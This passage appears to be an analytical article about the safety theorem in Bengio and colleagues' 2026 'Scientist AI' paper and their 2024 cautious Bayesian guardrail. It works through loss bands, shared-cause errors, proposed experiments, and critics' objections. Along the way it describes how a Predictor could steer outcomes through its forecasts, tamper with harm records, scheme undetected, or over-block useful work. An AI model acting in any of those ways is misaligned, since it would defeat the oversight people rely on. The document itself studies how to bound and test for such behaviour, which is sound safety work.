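In the paper's main example, a marker moves left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast when that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could steer the marker toward +3 by choosing among these forecasts. But if a consequence-invariant Predictor returns 0.75 at +2, it must return 0.25 at −2, so it can't push the marker to the right from both places. It can still steer the marker toward 0, because reversing left and right leaves 0 where it is.

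The protection therefore depends on whether a shuffle can swap the harm with an equally probable counterpart that the query language can express. For an escape from human oversight, it is hard to think of one. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it. They also concede that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behavior. The theorem's proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, but they rely on it to make one of its premises plausible.

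### The theorem and its proof

To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues divide the range of possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width. All Predictors whose loss falls within one interval form a *loss band*. Two numbers describe how common dangerous Predictors are:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share, in any band and at any step.

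Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The following made-up example has three bands and a C_bad of 50.

| Loss band | Dangerous at initialization, per million | Dangerous after training, at most, per million | Chance that the trained Predictor is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 5 | 1% |
| Medium | 1 | 50 | 9% |
| Low | 4 | 200 | 90% |

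The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.01 × 5 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.9 × 200, or about 185 in a million. The theorem gives a slightly looser limit of 50 × 4, or 200 in a million, because it applies the worst band's share to every band. The general proof likewise multiplies each band's share of dangerous Predictors by the chance of being in that band and adds up the results. It then replaces every share with C_bad × R_shell, which is at least as large. The chances of being in the bands add up to 1, so the total is at most C_bad × R_shell.

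Comparing Predictors within bands is sensible. Training moves networks to losses that random weights almost never reach, so even harmless training makes many kinds of Predictor far more common than they were at initialization. Comparing within a band removes the effect of this general improvement, so C_bad measures only whether training favors the dangerous Predictors over equally accurate ones.

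The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never produce a Predictor that initialization could not. A finite C_bad always exists, because queries have a limited length and answers a fixed number of digits, so there are finitely many possible Predictors. For example, if one Predictor in a million is dangerous at initialization and all of them are dangerous after training, C_bad is a million and the theorem limits the probability to 1. The theorem is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

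### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy at first. They suppose that this takes 100 wrongly approved replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

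0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They call the 1 percent illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share, regardless of how the errors are related.

But a network's 10,000 decisions about what to approve aren't independent, because the same weights produce them all and the replies in this example have much in common. Suppose a network judges replies partly by how warm they sound. It might approve affectionate replies that make users more dependent on the chatbot, and it would be as likely to do so for the hundredth user as for the first. A single internal criterion would cause all these errors, even though the network has no aim of harming anyone.

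The next table is also only an illustration. In every row, about 1 percent of Predictors make any given error.

| How the errors arise | Share of Predictors that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| From 100 independent causes, each present in 1 percent of Predictors | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| From three independent causes, each present in 1 percent | 1 in a million |
| Independently, except that one Predictor in a million has a criterion that causes them all | At least 1 in a million |
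| From one cause, present in 1 percent | 1 in 100 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for real networks. Testing many Predictors on one query at a time could not show which, because the error rate would be 1 percent in every case. The 2026 paper's geometric argument allows for shared causes, since it uses the effective number of *independent* errors a harm requires. A shared criterion could reduce that number from 10,000 to one, but the paper gives no method for estimating the number.

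Errors in real networks can share a cause. For example, the speech-recognition networks that Ginjala and colleagues trained differed widely in accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. If each word were an independent chance to make a mistake, these differences would almost average out over a large test.

An even simpler cause that many dangerous predictors could share is ignorance. The 2026 guardrail estimates the harm from releasing an answer and from withholding it, and blocks the answer if the first estimate is higher by a set amount. A network with random starting weights may return about one half for both, so the difference is close to zero and the guardrail approves all 10,000 replies. If the chatbot would harm its users when unfiltered, this untrained Predictor is dangerous, and so are most others like it. R_shell is set by the worst band, so it could be close to 1, which would make the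 theorem's limit useless for this harm.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting near one half makes false all-clears less likely. That is true for a guardrail that blocks any estimate above a fixed level, such as the 0.37 in the coin examples, but not for one that uses only the difference. Adding a fixed ceiling would solve the problem. So would the version of the theorem in the paper's Appendix B, which weights each band by the chance that training is still in it.

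### The geometry of a loss band

Appendix B gives a reason to expect dangerous Predictors to be rare within a band. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate per query. The loss roughly determines the vector's length but not its direction. A Predictor is dangerous only if a large part of this vector lies along the few coordinates that matter for the harm, which almost never happens for a random direction in a space with very many dimensions.

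Suppose m of the d coordinates matter for the harm, and all directions are equally likely. On average, those m coordinates contain a share m/d of the arrow's squared length. The probability that they contain at least some larger share v is no more than

exp( −(d/2) × KL(v ‖ m/d) )

where KL is the divergence for yes-or-no probabilities from the discussion of log loss. With 10,000 coordinates, of which 100 matter, the average share is 1 percent.

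| Share of the squared error that the harm requires | Upper limit on the share of dangerous Predictors |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 × 10⁻³¹⁴ |
| 2 percent | 3 in a billion |
| 1 percent or less | No useful limit |

This calculation supports the proponents because it implies that Dangerous Predictors should become rarer as training proceeds. As the loss falls, the arrow gets shorter, so a harm that requires a given amount of error takes up a larger share of it. But the table also shows that their rarity depends heavily on how much error the harm requires.

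Since real networks don't spread their errors evenly in all directions, the full bound adds three corrections. For a given band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most

exp( K_train + K_init + ln N − dΨ )

The last term, dΨ, measures how rare any one harmful pattern of errors is if Predictors are spread neutrally over the band, and N is the number of such patterns. K_init measures how strongly random starting weights favor dangerous Predictors compared with that neutral spread, and K_train measures how strongly training favors them. Bengio and colleagues expect ln N and K_train to grow with the number of independent errors a harm requires, which is far smaller than the number of possible queries. If so, dΨ easily outweighs these two terms.

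According to Remark B.4, dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter for harm lie along flat directions, in which a Predictor's answers can change a great deal without much effect on the loss. Catastrophic risks are a likely example, because even a tenfold underestimate of a tiny risk barely changes the loss. Putting extra training weight on questions about harm makes these directions only somewhat less flat, because the extra weight is divided among so many questions.

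The behavior of randomly initialized networks is also weak evidence about networks with a low loss. If reaching a low loss required correct answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, a network that guessed at random would succeed with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so nobody could find such a network by drawing starting weights. A network found that way would already contain the machinery it needs to predict well, and that machinery might include criteria that many answers share. Bengio and colleagues reasonably say that it would be very surprising if a randomly initialized Predictor achieved a complex harmful goal, but they recognize that their theorem needs the stronger claim that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.

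K_train depends on what the optimizer can detect, such as the size of the gradient it uses to update the weights. Suppose one in a million Predictors in a band is dangerous, but one in 1,000 of those with unusually small gradients is. If training ends only at Predictors with small gradients, dangerous ones become 1,000 times more common, and K_train is at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a link between gradient size and danger would have to be accidental, because no training signal depends on the consequences of the answers.

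A link could also arise because training favors shortcuts that save computation, such as the rule that left out how common each coin was. If one of those shortcuts also underestimates harm, training makes dangerous Predictors more common without responding to the harm. The ban on consequence-based training removes the most obvious reason for C_bad to be large, but not this one.

The proponents reply to objections about internal causes that errors must form a particular pattern to sustain the harm, whether they come from a hidden optimizer or an ordinary approximation. They add that errors spread over many outputs usually raise the loss enough to move the Predictor to a different band. This reply is fair for a criterion that distorts answers of every kind, but a narrower one, such as a criterion that affects only emotional conversations, could produce the harmful pattern while adding very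 little to the average loss.

### How to test the claim

In Remark 5.29 of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting points, record their losses, and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none would not prove it. They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics to sample rare networks at a chosen loss.

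Confirming by experiment that dangerous predictors are rare would be difficult. If researchers tested 1,000 independently trained networks and found none dangerous, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million networks. Such a test would at least measure the probability that the theorem is meant to limit, so researchers wouldn't need to know C_bad or R_shell separately.

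Testers would also have to recognize a dangerous Predictor, and the definition relies on a true posterior that nobody can compute for ordinary language. Small simulated worlds, where the exact posterior can be computed, are therefore the natural place to start. Researchers could check there whether errors about a stand-in harm tend to occur together. They could also follow another of the paper's suggestions and test whether, among networks with the same loss, gradients or other quantities available to the optimizer predict which ones make those errors.

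### A bound based on the most cautious theory

In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) relied on the posterior over theories instead of the rarity of dangerous networks. They asked how a guardrail could put an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. They compared the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote may overrule that member, so it is safer to listen to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

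The first version of their bound assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The guardrail uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior times probability of harm. For the three coins, with tails as the harm, the products are 0.090 for the coin of bias 0.2, 0.219 for the fair coin and 0.090 for the coin of bias 0.8. The guardrail therefore uses the fair coin's estimate of 0.5, which is higher than the posterior average of 0.399.

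Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. Eventually the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. They don't show how much data is enough. Three tosses are too few if the coin's real bias is 0.2, because the probability of harm is then 0.8.

The second version drops the independence assumption. It selects plausible theories by the same rule as the imitation system described earlier, in which a smaller α keeps more theories. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guardrail's estimate is never below the true theory's estimate. For the coins, an α of 0.1 keeps all three theories and gives an estimate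 of 0.8.

This guarantee can require great caution. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For 99 percent confidence, α must be below about 10⁻³⁰³, so the guardrail has to take extremely implausible theories into account.

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the second guardrail performed about as well as one that used the ordinary posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

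The cautious approach does have an advantage when the record of harm could differ from the actual harm, as with the screen in front of the camera. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

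### What critics have said

Much of the published criticism concerns the wider plan. Reader comments on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* date from May 2026, before the theorem appeared. One reader, Linch, doubted that a system that only answers questions could compete with systems that act. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that learning about causes requires taking actions. Bengio told Wiblin that developers could build an agent by asking the Predictor which actions would safely achieve a user's goal, and that similar mathematics would apply. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

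The online discussion *Bengio's alignment proposal* is more relevant to the mathematics. It responds to an earlier blog post in which Bengio outlined the cautious approach. One participant suggested that a posterior over many definitions of harm might include both the right definition and the misleading one, so the system could reject any plan that was harmful under either one. Another replied that a Bayesian network could still be scheming, because training doesn't distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident false one in cases that people can't check.

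A skeptic in the same discussion argued that the posterior would also include the rule "predict harm whenever a human wouldn't understand what's going on", which isn't especially improbable, so the system would block almost everything useful. Another participant said that blocking too much is not dangerous in itself, but that developers would probably reduce the caution until the system became useful. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's averaged estimate instead of the most pessimistic one, so it should block less, but it loses the earlier guarantee.

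*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that LessWrong rejected under its rule against machine-written posts, criticizes the assumption that the true theory has a positive prior probability. It argues that checking this assumption would require knowing that the system models the world adequately, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the assumption fails, the posterior still settles on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence when the data are independent, so the note is wrong to claim that the result has no fallback.

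But that fallback doesn't preserve the limit on harm. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.35, the closest of the three theories is the fair coin. With enough tosses, the guardrail therefore estimates the probability of tails at 0.5, when it is actually 0.65.

Both versions of the bound also assume the exact posterior is available. Suppose a network supplies the posterior instead and has dropped the theory that the coin has bias 0.2. With α at 0.1, the most pessimistic theory left is that the coin is fair, and the guardrail's estimate of harm falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The guardrail can't rely on the most cautious theory if the network's own criterion has already excluded it. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of the posterior.
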